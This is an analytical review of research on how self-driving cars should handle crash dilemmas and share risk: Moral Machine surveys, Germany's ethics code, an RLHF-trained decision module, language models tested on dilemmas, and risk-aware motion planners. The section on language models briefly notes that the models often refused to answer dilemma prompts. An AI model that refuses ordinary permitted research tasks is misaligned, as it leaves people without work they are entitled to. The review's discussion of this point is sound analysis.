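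Some of the national differences cast doubt on the answers as a guide for engineers. In countries with greater economic inequality, users treated rich and poor characters less equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular exposure to inequality may shape people's moral preferences. A car programmed to match those preferences would then reproduce the inequality on the road.

The team suggests that governments hold proper public consultations, and it didn't propose programming cars by popular vote. The experiment's users chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The scenarios also made every death certain and every character perfectly recognizable, which the team calls technologically unrealistic. A car's sensors can't distinguish an executive from a homeless person with nearly that much certainty.

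### Choosing at the wheel

People who respond to a dilemma by clicking on a picture have no time limit and don't have to steer at anybody. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, made the choice more lifelike by putting people in a virtual car, with a headset and headphones. The car moved through fog at a constant 36 km/h. When figures appeared ahead, the driver had four seconds to choose a lane with the arrow keys. The analysis used data from 189 people, whose average age was 24.

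Most drivers saved the larger group. With one adult in one lane and two in the other, 7 of the 189 drivers hit the pair. Seven also hit the larger group when it had six people, and 12 did when it had four. Drivers also tended to spare the younger of two people. To check that they weren't just avoiding the smaller figure, the researchers included a kneeling adult as short as the child, and drivers still spared the child more often.

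Faulhaber and colleagues expected people to be reluctant to drive on the pavement, where pedestrians have a right to feel safe. But most drivers went onto it and hit one person to save a larger group on the road. This matters for anti-social driving because the drivers gave little weight to pedestrians' fair expectation that cars will stay off the pavement when breaking it would save more people.

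In the last part, drivers could go over a cliff to spare a group of two to seven people. About half consistently chose to do so, even for the smallest groups. In the model that best fitted everyone's choices, drivers generally switched to sacrificing themselves when five lives were at stake.

These drivers seem more willing to sacrifice themselves than the car buyers in the surveys, but driving off a virtual cliff put them in no danger. Some participants also said that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one drove into the group to stop the car. Of the original 216 people, 15 didn't finish because they felt sick or disagreed with the set-up, so the results may leave out some of those who most disliked hitting anybody.

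The experiment's virtual car also had no brake, which ruled out the most obvious response and was the only reason the drivers faced a dilemma. At 36 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in four seconds, and moderate braking could stop it in less than half that distance.

### What if people want equal treatment?

The Moral Machine doesn't let users say that a person's sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affects the results. They gave 2,352 people in the US and the UK one of two versions of the same questions. Among people who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women, but among those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so.

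A second survey gave 843 Americans the extra option of deciding who to save and who to kill without considering their features. Large majorities still chose this option for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white pedestrians. Their combined choices might reveal racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with cars that act on it.

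In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues accept that their users couldn't state a preference for equality directly, but they think Bigman and Gray's wording made equality too attractive. The first two options in the original survey mention killing and the third doesn't. The third could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The less favorable wording in the second survey lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

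They also published data from a part of the Moral Machine where users set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning no preference. The 585,531 users still showed clear preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint. The results conflicted on social status, where users' clicks had favoured high-status characters but their sliders favoured equality.

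The sliders don't fully answer the objection, because each one started near the preference the software had estimated from the user's earlier clicks, which may have encouraged people to leave it there. Still, the two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that most people, when given the chance to say so, don't want a car to favour the rich, the fit or women, and the disagreement that matters for policy is about children.

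Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer the word "impartiality" for equal treatment, meaning that victims' personal characteristics don't influence the decision. This rules out some reasons for a choice but doesn't determine where the car should steer. Tossing a coin, alternating between staying on course and swerving, and always staying on course would all be impartial.

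Paulo and colleagues offered people these three rules in dilemmas about age, sex and social status. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and they found staying on course the most attractive way to achieve it. But Paulo and colleagues also show that staying on course can work badly as the only rule. Suppose a car is heading for a mother and her child, and can save either one by swerving. Staying on course kills both. A better procedure ranks saving lives first, so it discards the option that kills both and then picks at random between the other two.

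### Rare dilemmas and ordinary traffic

Critics of these experiments often object that such crashes almost never happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often they do, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They argue that people need to agree in advance on what a car should do, however rare the cases are. They have a point, because a car's planner will do something in such a crash whether or not anybody has thought about it. *How does the method change what we measure?* argues more modestly that the experiments can't provide a blueprint for cars but can show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations.

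The objection about realism is harder to answer. Besides the uncertainty that Foot noted, Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the trolley problem offers only two options, and that some versions leave out how the situation arose, including who created the danger. A car's planner also has no default path. It calculates the straight path the same way as every other path, so "doing nothing" is as much a programmed choice as swerving.

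Geisslinger and colleagues cite an argument that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to the trolley case because of how tyres grip the road. They answer that this fails when the obstacles are at different distances. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that participants in one survey wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best outcome.

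Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied everyday traffic rather than unavoidable deaths. In one of their scenes, a mother is driving her child to school when the light turns yellow. The researchers varied her character (caring or abusive), her action (stopping or speeding up to beat the red light) and the result (arriving on time or having a minor collision). In the first of two studies, 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was, on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, good character raised the rating by 2.39 points, a good result by 1.05, and obeying the traffic rule by only 0.14.

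That last average combines two opposite effects. Ethicists who watched a video rated rule-following 1.66 points higher than rule-breaking, while those who read a text rated it 1.37 points lower. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though readers may have seen the violations as trivial. In the second study, 146 students watched the scenes on a 360-degree screen. Obeying the rules and avoiding a collision each added less than one point to the ratings, and good character added about three.

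If people judged self-driving cars the same way, obeying the rules would do little to make a car seem well-behaved. But every driver in these scenes was human, and other research found that people hold self-driving cars and human drivers to different standards. The drivers in the scenes also showed their character through acts such as cruelty to a child or a dog, which have no equivalent in a car. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that gentle braking or courtesy at junctions could convey character in a similar way, but they haven't tested this.

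The first study also measured the ethicists' psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of empathy, and found no link with their judgements. The ethicists were rating somebody else's driving, so this result can't show how they would drive.

### Rank people, ignore their traits or compare risks

Governments can decide what a car may do to people, a question that experiments can't settle. Engineers and regulators have three main ways to deal with dilemmas. They can rank the possible victims, forbid any ranking by personal traits, or treat a dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk.

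The Moral Machine results could be turned into a ranking of whom to spare, with babies and children near the top, which would give a car's planner a clear answer. But the ranking would depend on the country, and applying it would require facts about strangers that a car can't reliably detect. Ranking people by status would also be hard to defend, because the public prefers equality when asked directly.

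Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, who spent ten months on ethical rules for self-driving cars and published them in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE, the car must damage property rather than injure a person, and when an accident is unavoidable, it may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained in the Technical University of Munich's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that the people who write the software should not decide who survives a crash.

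Even under a ban on using personal traits, programmers who tell the car to stay on course know that somebody in front of it will die. The ban does prevent them from deciding against a particular kind of person.

The code matches public opinion in putting human life above animal life, but differs from it on children. Awad and colleagues don't claim that the public is right, but they warn of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They read the code as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The code also forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who aren't involved, which the virtual drivers who hit a lone pedestrian on the pavement may have done.

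Germany has since put the ban into law. The Bavarian research institute bidt, citing the German Road Traffic Act, notes that guidelines and laws now require protection for third parties and vulnerable road users and prohibit decisions based on personal characteristics. The two requirements are compatible because cyclists get extra protection for not having a car body around them, whatever their age or sex.

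The third approach is to compare risks. In an invented example, a car that keeps straight has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian. Steering slightly left cuts this to 2% but adds a 30% chance of scraping a parked van. If hitting the pedestrian counts as a harm of 100 and scraping the van as 5, the risk is 10 for going straight and 3.5 for steering left. The trolley problem has the same form, except that the outcomes are certain. A planner that handles risk well therefore needs no separate program for dilemmas.

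Geisslinger and colleagues favour this approach because it works in every driving situation and lets the car act before a dilemma develops. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner they later built that shares out risk among road users.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The report recommended managing dilemmas through shared ethical principles and principles for distributing risk, and reducing the inequality between vulnerable and well-protected road users. This shifts attention from the final second of a crash to how the car was driving beforehand, when a considerate driver can do much more good.

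Treating dilemmas as risk still leaves a hard choice about personal traits. At the same speed, a crash is more likely to kill a frail old person than a healthy young adult. If a planner includes age in its estimate of harm, it will steer away from the older person, which is the opposite of what Moral Machine users wanted. Leaving age out means underestimating the harm to the older person. The German ban suggests leaving it out, which makes the estimate less accurate for the sake of equal treatment.

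### A model trained on two people's preferences

A planner could also learn ethics from human judgements instead of a written rule. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is rewarded for outputs the second predicts they will prefer.

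The Ethical Decision Head is an add-on for a driving system. It takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and it chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. In training, an action a in situation s earns the reward

R_total(s, a) = α R_base(s, a) + β R_learned(s, a) + λ R_explicit(s, a)

R_base covers basic safety constraints, R_learned is the predicted human judgement, and R_explicit is a written ethical rule. The default weights are α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and λ = 0, so the predicted human judgement has the most weight and the written rule has none.

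Setting λ to 1 switches on one of two rules. The utilitarian rule subtracts points in proportion to the number of pedestrians the car hits. The "Kantian" rule subtracts 100 points for any swerve that hits someone. The software limits the learned score to between −3 and 3, so human preferences can add or subtract at most 2.1 points (0.7 × 3). They could never outweigh the Kantian penalty, which would in effect be a hard constraint.

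The learned score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into numbers. If trajectories A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

The team wrote 200 crash scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many people are in each direction, and calls for a single decision. The experiment involved no driving, even in simulation. A codebook of written instructions determined the correct answers. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. This was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course.

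The human preferences came from two people at a college who had never studied these ethical theories. They picked the trajectory they considered more ethically appropriate from each pair.

After two million training steps with these preferences, the model gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would have scored 50% across all 200 scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, the trained model favoured self-sacrifice over minimizing casualties, as the raters had tended to reward self-sacrifice. When the team trained the model directly on the reward from its environment, without human preferences, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

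That figure is the highest point on a training curve, while the 42.5% comes from the test scenarios, so the two aren't directly comparable. The training curve with human preferences levelled off near 50%, which is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. Some gap was likely because the codebook counts only casualties, while the raters could consider other things.

The raters' preference for self-sacrifice matters for the claim that machines would behave better with something like human feeling. Mbrice and colleagues think the raters responded to apparent heroism rather than to the number of people saved. If so, a machine given human feeling would also acquire whatever distorts that feeling, and more people may die as a result.

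But self-sacrifice is close to the opposite of anti-social driving. The raters preferred a car that took harm on itself to one that steered it towards others, which is a mistake only if cars should minimize casualties. A driver who swerves into a wall to save a child is a hero, but a car that does the same has no life of its own to give and sacrifices its passenger instead. The raters weren't in the car, and Bonnefon and colleagues found that admiration for such cars fades when people imagine riding in one. An emotion that helps people judge what they should give up themselves may be a poor guide to when a machine should sacrifice someone else.

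With only two raters, the study is too small to settle any of this. One person's odd habits can shape much of the data, and Mbrice and colleagues say their finding applies only to this pair. Larger samples gave different results. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian, and Moral Machine users barely favoured pedestrians over passengers. Mbrice and colleagues also didn't measure the raters' emotions, so the link to feeling is an interpretation.

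The model sometimes swerved right but never left. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that the raters disliked actively redirecting harm, but such a dislike should discourage swerving in either direction. Elsewhere they attribute the drop in performance to the reward model fitting noise in the preferences. Noise seems a better explanation for why the model never swerved left, and it would mean that part of the result has nothing to do with human morality.

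The Kantian half of the experiment can't show that duties are easier to learn than consequences. The right answer is always "maintain course", so a model can score 100% without using any information about who is on the road. Mbrice and colleagues recognize this and use this half only to check that their training software works.

The rule is also a crude version of Kant's principle that people must never be used merely as a means. A car that swerves away from five people and hits one hasn't used that person to save the others, because the swerve would have saved them even if the lane had been empty. The codebook would also mark a harmless swerve as wrong, although the written penalty allows it.

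### Language models on the Moral Machine

Large language models learn a lot about human preferences from their training text, without raters having to judge crashes. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave Moral Machine scenarios to 75 versions of such models. Most answered 10,000 scenarios, but the slower ones that reason at length before answering received 5,000. Takemoto then calculated the strength of each model's nine preferences and measured their overall distance, D, from the human averages.

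Larger models were closer to people. If S is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, the distance shrank roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance from people by about 21%, so halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation in distance between models. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, and it helped small models most. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, but nearly all of them came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to reveal a slow trend.

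Takemoto treats a smaller distance as better moral alignment, which is questionable because the human averages include the preferences for women, the fit and people of high status. A model that ignored these traits, as the German code requires, would score worse than an otherwise identical model that copied them. The test therefore measures how well a model reproduces what people clicked on, including a status bias that the same users rejected when they set the sliders.

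*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) turned the instructions from the earlier surveys into prompts. In the first tests, the models often refused to answer because of their built-in safety mechanisms. Refusing may be sensible for a chatbot, and it resembles the option that Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, but it is no use in a car's planner because the car keeps moving towards someone even if the software makes no choice.

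## Simulation tests of planners that share out risk

A planner distributes risk among road users long before a crash becomes unavoidable. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, for example, moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk, while moving towards the truck raises the risk to the car's own passengers, because the truck is much heavier. Geisslinger (2024) uses this example in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* to frame the ethics of self-driving cars as a question of who bears how much risk.

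Research teams have built planners that deliberately share out risk and compared them in simulation with selfish planners, which account only for the danger to their own car. Unlike a survey, a simulation tests how the software drives, and it can include thousands of dangerous encounters without hurting anyone.

### The Munich planner

This line of research began at the Technical University of Munich with the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. A neural network predicts where every other road user is likely to be, and the planner calculates the probability of colliding with each one at each moment of each trajectory. It multiplies that probability by the expected harm, and the highest result along a trajectory is the risk that trajectory poses to that road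 user.

The expected harm depends on how violently a crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions of travel. A second formula converts this change into a harm H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

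The team fitted the constants to US crash records so that H approximates the probability of a serious injury. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit, and a separate set of constants applies to people not enclosed in a vehicle. The formula leaves out age and sex, as the German ethics code requires.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 4 metres per second. The crash changes the cyclist's speed by about 5.7 metres per second and the car's by about 0.3. The passengers would hardly feel it, so a planner that counts only their risk would give little weight to avoiding the cyclist.

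Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. Valid trajectories are at the top, followed by those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, those that lead to a collision, and those that the car physically can't drive. The planner chooses only from the highest level that isn't empty. If that is the valid level, the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress. At any lower level, it counts only risk. The maximum acceptable risk therefore works like a hard constraint, except that the planner can still choose a trajectory when all of them exceed it. In such an emergency, saving time can't influence the choice.

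The risk part of the cost function combines four principles, because the European Commission's expert group had advised against relying on a single one:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk of all road users. J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. This harm would otherwise be much larger than the other terms, so the planner shrinks it by raising it to a power γ of at least 1. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle counts.

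The responsibility term, J_R, gives less weight to risks to people who helped create the danger. Each road user is assigned a responsibility value between 0 and almost 1. The value rises if they break traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle, or have the best chance of preventing the crash, like a driver approaching another car from behind. The team hopes this will discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road and relying on self-driving cars to stop.

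Many people would find it callous for a car to take less care around a cyclist who has just jumped a red light. The car may also assign fault to the wrong person. The team itself points out the difference between a careless pedestrian and one running for their life, which sensors can't detect. Geisslinger adds that another driver may be reacting to a vehicle that the car can't see.

The formula for the responsibility term also seems to contain a mistake. The Bayes term divides the risks by the number of road users, but the responsibility term as printed doesn't. With three people in the scene, a person's responsibility above one third would then outweigh their share of the Bayes term, so putting them in more danger could lower the total cost. The paper says the planner must never aim for this, so the printed formula is probably just missing the division.

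### Two ways to pass a cyclist

In an invented example, trajectory A passes a cyclist closely, and trajectory B leaves more room but brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Total risk | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| Difference in risk (equality) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
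| Average plus difference | 0.08 | 0.055 |

A selfish planner chooses A because it is safer for the car. A planner that minimizes total risk also chooses A, even though it counts the cyclist's safety as much as the passengers'. Adding the equality term at the same weight as the Bayes term changes the choice to B, although the total risk rises from 0.08 to 0.09. A weight just over a sixth of the Bayes term's is enough to change the choice.

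Choosing B every time would cause slightly more harm overall across many such encounters, so a utilitarian could reasonably object. But the passengers gain from overtaking and the cyclist doesn't, which is a good reason for the passengers to bear more of the risk.

The maximin term can favour the option with the higher risk. Suppose A is a slow pass with a 10% chance of a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist, and B is a faster one with a 5% chance of a harm of 0.8. The cyclist's risk is still 0.06 under A and 0.04 under B, but maximin favours A because its worst outcome is less severe.

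### Do the principles contradict each other?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal that had published the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other in some situations.

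Geisslinger's dissertation gives examples of such conflicts. A planner that followed only the equality principle would choose certain, greatest possible harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight injury to one, because the two people's risks are equal. With only the Bayes principle, it would choose a 50% chance of the greatest harm to one person over a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people. Geisslinger treats these cases as a reason to combine the principles, since the others can outweigh one that gives an absurd answer.

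This is a good reply to the objection that the principles conflict, but every close case then depends on the weights, and none of the principles determines them. The objection about context is harder to answer. The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to judge the basic arrangements of a society, and it isn't obvious that the same principle should govern how a car steers over two seconds.

Geisslinger tried to obtain the weights from an online survey. Participants answered nine questions about how to distribute risk between two people without knowing which of them they would be, an approach that also comes from Rawls. The average weights from 247 people's answers were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.35 for maximin and 0.12 for equality. Some combination of the three principles matched all nine answers for about 81% of participants, compared with about 7% expected from random answers. The principles therefore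 describe fairly well how these people think about risk.

But most of the participants were men in their twenties, Germans were heavily overrepresented, and individual weights varied widely. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. In the example above, the car still chooses B under the survey's Bayes and equality weights, but only by 0.0251 to 0.0260, so weights from a slightly different group of participants could have sent it past the cyclist on the closer path.

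The critics also want the public involved. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, sums up the message of a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair as "we the people have to decide who to save".

### Two thousand scenarios

The Munich team compared its planner with a standard one that ignored risk and a selfish one that minimized only its own car's risk. The tests used 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be safety-critical. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning programs solved at most half of their problems.

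In the original test, which weighted all the principles equally, the ethical planner moved risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and also tried each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions.

| Planner | Car | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
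|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused 56% less harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish one, while harm to the car rose by about 6%. This is the best evidence from the simulations that including other people in the cost function protects the most vulnerable.

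The total was 47% lower with the ethical planner than with the standard one, but the selfish planner achieved about 98% of that reduction. A collision involves two parties, so a car that avoids crashes to protect itself usually protects the other party too. Cyclists and pedestrians benefit much less, because a crash that hardly affects the car can injure them badly.

The selfish planner may even have been too careful around cyclists. *Learning to Drive Ethically* lists constants for the same harm formula, and with these the formula assigns the car's passengers a harm of about 0.01 even when their speed doesn't change. Geisslinger considers this error unimportant, though he acknowledges that the true value is zero, because it should matter only when both parties are standing still. But the car's speed also barely changes when it hits a cyclist, so the formula gives a selfish planner a small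 penalty for such a collision that an accurate harm estimate wouldn't.

The extra protection came with more harm to the car's passengers and also to other road users, mainly people in other vehicles. Harm to this second group rose from 3.16 with the selfish planner to 4.23 with the ethical one. There were few accidents, so part of this increase may be chance. Still, it complicates the idea that an ethical car simply accepts more danger to protect everyone else.

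The results for single principles support Kirchmair and Paulo's concern. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but total harm was 36% higher than with Bayes alone. Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk. Bayes alone led to nearly the same harm to vulnerable road users as the full ethical planner and less total harm, so the other two principles added little at the survey weights.

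All the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so a vehicle behind could drive straight into it if it slowed down. Because only the car could act to avoid a collision, assigning responsibility was pointless. The team therefore left out of the tests the responsibility term, which raises the most difficult ethical questions about the planner.

Geisslinger also reports that the selfish and ethical planners choose almost the same path in most individual scenes. A bystander probably could not tell which one was driving. The difference appears only in the accident figures, after a great many journeys.

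### A ceiling on risk

In another of Geisslinger's simulations, the car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a maximum acceptable risk, the planner overtakes, because it heavily penalizes driving far below its target speed. The slower the car goes, the more risk the planner accepts. The same flaw made the weighted-sum planner squeeze past the cyclist once the delay penalty had grown large enough.

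With the maximum set at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, every overtaking trajectory becomes invalid and the car stays behind the scooter. The planner does this without a special rule about scooters or safe gaps. However, when Geisslinger shortened the planning period from two seconds to one, the planner could no longer assess the danger of overtaking properly.

Geisslinger then added a limit on risk to the ethical planner in all 2,000 scenarios. A limit of 10⁻⁵ worked best and reduced total harm by 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00. Switching from selfish to ethical planning had reduced it by only 2%. However, the limit hardly changed how harm was shared between the groups, so it can't replace the principles that distribute risk.

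A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ increased the harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes when nobody else reacts. In real traffic, the drivers behind would usually brake, and excessive caution would mostly hold them up. The Munich team doesn't propose a final limit because it considers this a question of how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility.

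The planner is also slower than a standard one. Calculating risk and responsibility added 145% to the planning time per trajectory in an unoptimized prototype on a laptop. Geisslinger had not yet tested it in a vehicle, but planned to install parts of it in the university's research van.

### EthicAR

The Munich planner applies its formula to every trajectory while the car is driving. EthicAR, the system in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead uses nearly the same formula during training, so that the software learns to avoid risky behaviour. EthicAR picks a target speed, a lane position and a planning time, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path.

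During training, the software earns a reward for making progress and arriving, and loses points for leaving the road or hitting something. It must also keep a separate ethical cost below a limit η. The cost combines the Bayes, equality and maximin terms at equal weights. If π is the software's policy for choosing actions, J(π) its expected reward and D(π) its expected cost, training looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

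The number λ again sets how heavily risk is penalised, but here the training process adjusts it. When risk exceeds the limit, λ rises and risky behaviour is penalised more. When risk is below the limit, λ falls, so the software has little incentive to be safer than the limit requires.

The researchers trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in US cities and tested it on 75 others. The selfish version counted only the car's own risk in its cost, and a standard version had no such cost at all. Even these versions lost points for collisions, and more for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle, so neither was completely indifferent to other people. At the strictest limit, the average risks and their spreads were:

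| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Selfish | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Ethical | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

As in Munich, most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The selfish version achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk to others. The ethical version's average risk to others was 28% lower than the selfish version's, but the spread of its results was larger than their average, and the two versions' results overlap heavily.

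The ethical version was also safer for its own passengers at the two stricter limits, though not at the loosest one. The researchers conclude that cooperative driving benefits everybody, which may be partly true. But software trained only to protect the car should protect it at least as well, if the training works. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the same limit can be strict for one cost formula and lenient for another.

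Two weaker versions of the system give more reason for caution. One had no memory of earlier moments, and the other got no extra practice on rare, dangerous situations. The researchers trained each version in selfish and ethical modes at three limits. In five of the six comparisons, the ethical mode put other people at greater risk than the selfish mode. Without memory, for example, the risk to others at the strictest limit was 0.213 in ethical mode and 0.158 in selfish mode. Software given a considerate objective can therefore drive less considerately if it learns that objective badly.

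One of the recorded scenes closely resembles the cyclist problem from the beginning. The car follows a cyclist on a two-way road, and the oncoming lane is full of slow traffic. The standard version moved sideways until it was no longer heading straight for the cyclist, then immediately tried to force its way past with a very small gap. Both weaker versions attempted similar overtakes, but EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist and kept its distance.

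Most observers would call the standard version's overtake anti-social and EthicAR's behaviour considerate. But the researchers didn't show how the selfish version of EthicAR handled this scene, and it might also have stayed behind, simply to avoid the oncoming cars.

In another scene, EthicAR had the right of way but still gave a cyclist more room and let another car merge in front of it. The standard version and one of the weaker versions crashed into that car.

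The tests assumed that the car perceives everything around it correctly. To calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers used the paths they actually took, with some random error added. A car on the road can't know where a cyclist will go next, so its risk estimates would be less accurate than those in the tests.

### Risk from the other driver's point of view

The Munich planner and EthicAR estimate everyone's risk from the information available to their own car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticizes the Munich planner for this and says it ignores differences in both uncertainty and severity between road users. The criticism is only partly right, because the harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values for the same crash. But the planner doesn't account for whether the cyclist knows the car is coming.

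The researchers therefore calculate two risks for each encounter. The egoistic risk uses the self-driving car's uncertainty about how the other vehicle will move, and the altruistic risk uses the other driver's uncertainty about how the self-driving car will move. Collective risk is the average of the two. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for similar differences in how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Calculating the altruistic risk is a simple form of cognitive empathy, since it takes into account what another person can predict. But reliable models of other drivers' uncertainty don't exist yet, so the researchers set that uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

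The simulations covered 683 scenarios with T-junctions, merging traffic and a US highway. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the self-driving car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the uncertainty. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass.

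Pure altruism produced the highest total risk. It exposed the car to much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than collective planning did. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car also covered up to 11% less ground on average than the egoistic one.

Collective planning can still produce forceful driving. In a merging scene, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict its path well. When they assumed more uncertainty, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back. The researchers consider both responses appropriate. A driver at the edge of the narrow gap might call the first one cutting in, and would be right if drivers couldn't predict the car's path that well.

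Collective planning also doesn't guarantee extra protection for a cyclist. If the two risks in the earlier example are the car's egoistic risk and the cyclist's altruistic risk, averaging them gives 0.04 for trajectory A and 0.045 for B. The collective planner therefore chooses A, the close pass, as the selfish planner does.

### Why it matters that nobody brakes

Aggressive drivers often rely on other people to prevent a crash. A driver who pushes into a small gap, for example, gains a few seconds by making the driver behind brake. In the Munich and collective-risk studies, the simulated vehicles never braked in response to the self-driving car, so the same move would have ended in a collision. Selfish planners therefore had to leave more room than they would need to on a real road, and the studies may underestimate how badly such planners would treat other drivers.

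The tests may also overestimate the ethical planners. Real people would soon learn that a very accommodating car always gives way, and some would take advantage of it. Such a car could wait a long time at a busy junction, with a queue growing behind it. None of the studies measured how long the car delayed other people.

The results also don't measure fear. A pass with a low calculated risk can still frighten a cyclist, who hears the car approaching from behind but doesn't know how confident the software is about its path. The altruistic risk comes closest to measuring fear, but only through uncertainty levels that the researchers chose.

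The studies also differ in how much their risk figures prove. They scored EthicAR and the collective planner with largely the same formulas the planners had been trained or programmed to satisfy. A low score shows that the software did what its designers asked, but people are safer only if the formula describes real danger accurately. The Munich harm figures are stronger evidence because they come from simulated collisions, although they still depend on the harm formula. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a planner that counts other people's risk will injure fewer cyclists and pedestrians than one that doesn't, but the size of the difference on a real road is unknown.

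## The argument that rules without feeling produce sociopathic machines

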